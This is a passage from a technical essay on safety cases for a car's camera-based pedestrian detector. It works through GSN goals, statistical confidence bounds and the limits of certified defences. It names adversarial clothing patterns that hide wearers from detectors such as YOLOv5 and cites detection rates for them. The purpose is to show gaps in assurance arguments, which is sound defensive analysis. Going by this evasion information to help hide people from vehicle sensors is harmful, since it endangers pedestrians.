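Goal 6 describes a scratch by its area, which a mechanic can measure. The used lenses need scratches in many places, including where a pedestrian on a collision course would appear. Neither Shahbeigi and colleagues nor Gauerhof and colleagues had test results for worn cameras, so this goal would start without evidence.

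YOLOv5 would fail Goal 7 if the list included the MotionPatch clothes, though a detector designed to resist such patterns might do better. Its maker should apply the 1% limit to each garment separately. In a pooled test of 3,000 encounters, 20 failures would still support an overall failure rate below 1%. But if one garment caused all 20, the detector's failure rate for that garment would be about 7%, and an attacker would choose to wear it.

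The list in Goal 7 also goes out of date. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested clothing against YOLOv5n, a small detector, in ten videos made for research on roadside cameras. While the wearers moved, the detector found them in 52% to 57% of cases with AdvReal, the most recent rival pattern, and in 29% to 36% with the paper's own pattern. AdvTiles, from Wang and colleagues, appeared within weeks, so the list would soon have needed two new entries.

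Goal 8 requires certificates for 99% of encounters, while ObjectSeeker's proof covered only about 10% of objects. The goal also accepts any box that touches the person, the same lenient rule as in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*. An engineer can use that rule for both attack goals, as long as another part of the safety case shows that the car brakes in response to such boxes.

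Goal 9 stays undeveloped because no defence or proof covers whole garments. Goal 1 is therefore not established, even if all the other sub-goals are true. The manufacturer could narrow Goal 1 to pedestrians who aren't wearing a pattern designed to hide them, and refer to the cybersecurity case for those who are. It should state that exclusion in Goal 1, so that someone who reads only the top box will see it.

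### Whether the narrow claims add up

A critic could accept Goals 2 to 8 and still reject Goal 1, even when considering only accidental causes. None of the goals covers rain, or fog combined with a scratched lens, so the detector could meet every threshold and still fail badly in either condition.

Under the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's rules for Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), placing sub-goals beneath a goal asserts that they are sufficient to establish it, but the diagram doesn't show why. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) adds that the notation also leaves the logic connecting them to expert judgment. A reader can't always tell whether a goal needs all its sub-goals or only one of them.

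Herd and colleagues attach a justification and a degree of belief to each step of the argument. In their example, every step has a belief of 0.95, so belief in the top goal is only 0.86 even with perfect evidence at the bottom. Leaving one goal undeveloped in the example lowers belief very little, because other evidence supports the same claim. The same would not be true of the pedestrian detector, because a good result in fog can't make up for missing evidence about clothing.

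According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), an argument needs a "side-claim" explaining why its sub-claims are adequate, unless they logically imply the main claim. The argument here lacks a side-claim, which would have to be about coverage, meaning how much of what the car will meet falls under one of the sub-goals.

For accidental causes, an engineer can calculate this. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, provide a safety-case template that adds up narrow claims with the law of total probability. Applied to encounters, it reads

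P(failure) = Σ over listed conditions of P(failure in the condition) × P(condition) + P(failure outside the list)

The listed conditions must not overlap, so fog with a scratched lens becomes a condition of its own. Suppose they cover 98% of encounters and the detector fails in at most 1% of each. If nothing is known about the other 2%, the engineer has to assume that they all fail:

0.98 × 1% + 2% ≈ 3%

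Two thirds of this limit comes from untested conditions. Extending the list of tested conditions to cover 99.5% of encounters would lower the limit to 1.5% without any change to the detector.

Salay and colleagues worked through a case with a LiDAR detector and a stopped car ahead. The tracker loses the car after nine misses in a row, and five more frames without braking lead to a crash, so a crash needs at least 14 misses during the approach. They tested the detector separately in ordinary and in crowded scenes:

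| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Upper limit on the chance of 14 or more misses | 0.001% | 0.2% |

Crowded scenes make up only about 4% of the total but contribute 89% of the calculated risk. The detector did slightly better in them than in other scenes, but their limit is higher because the team had so few crowded frames. Testing more crowded frames would therefore be the quickest way to strengthen this safety case.

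The last row assumes that misses are independent. If the 6.7% came entirely from cars that the detector never detects, the chance of 14 or more misses in ordinary scenes would also be 6.7%, nearly 6,000 times the calculated limit. Salay and colleagues acknowledge this problem for unusual-looking cars and suggest a separate formula for them, and people in adversarial clothes would need one too. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) later reused the template for an image-based detector, with the same nine and five misses.

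The template also contains a goal for everything outside the list. Salay and colleagues point to a US catalogue of crash scenarios as possible evidence. It covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles. But those crashes involved human drivers, who can still see someone wearing a printed pattern that hides them from a detector. The catalogue could therefore look nearly complete and still leave out adversarial clothing.

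Combinations of conditions are another likely gap. In an example by Werling and colleagues, a team measures how four factors affect the distance at which a sensor detects a vehicle. When the team varies one factor at a time over 100 trials, the vehicle's angle seems not to matter. When it tests all 16 combinations in 96 trials, the angle turns out to matter a great deal at high speed. The data come from a formula, with each factor set to −1 (low) or +1 (high). The part that involves the angle is

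−2 × angle − 2 × angle × speed

The two terms cancel at low speed and add up at high speed. Testing fog, noise and blur separately could hide an effect in the same way.

Werling and colleagues expect most combinations of many factors to have negligible effects, so testing pairs would be a sensible compromise. Excluding attacks, Shahbeigi and colleagues' tables list 21 factors, which form 210 pairs. Testing that many is feasible, but it assumes that three factors together rarely have an effect that no two of them have.

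Confidence in the whole argument can also be lower than confidence in each claim. Goals 2 to 8 contain 16 separate claims, because Goal 7 covers ten garments. With 95% confidence in each, the confidence that all 16 are true could be as low as 20%. Raising it to 95% would take 574 encounters per claim instead of 300.

Shared data make this worse, and more encounters of the same kind can't fix it. Goals 2, 4 and 5 use the same recordings, so if those contain no children, the evidence for all three claims leaves children out. Herd and colleagues note that much of the arithmetic for combining evidence assumes independent sources, and that evidence from the same dataset often breaks this assumption. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without considering common causes and different limits of validity. An engineer could reduce the problem by recording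 different streets and people for each goal.

With enough data, narrow claims about accidental causes of failure can add up to a broad one. Untested causes weaken the broad claim in proportion to how often they occur.

Attacks have no known frequency, so every pattern that the broad threat model allows must fall within at least one narrow claim that the evidence supports. Goals 7 and 8 leave out most printed clothing, and adding more garments to Goal 7 would not cover the rest. To develop Goal 9, a manufacturer would need either a certificate that still succeeds when the pattern covers most of the body or an argument that the car detects the person by some means that printed clothing can't affect.
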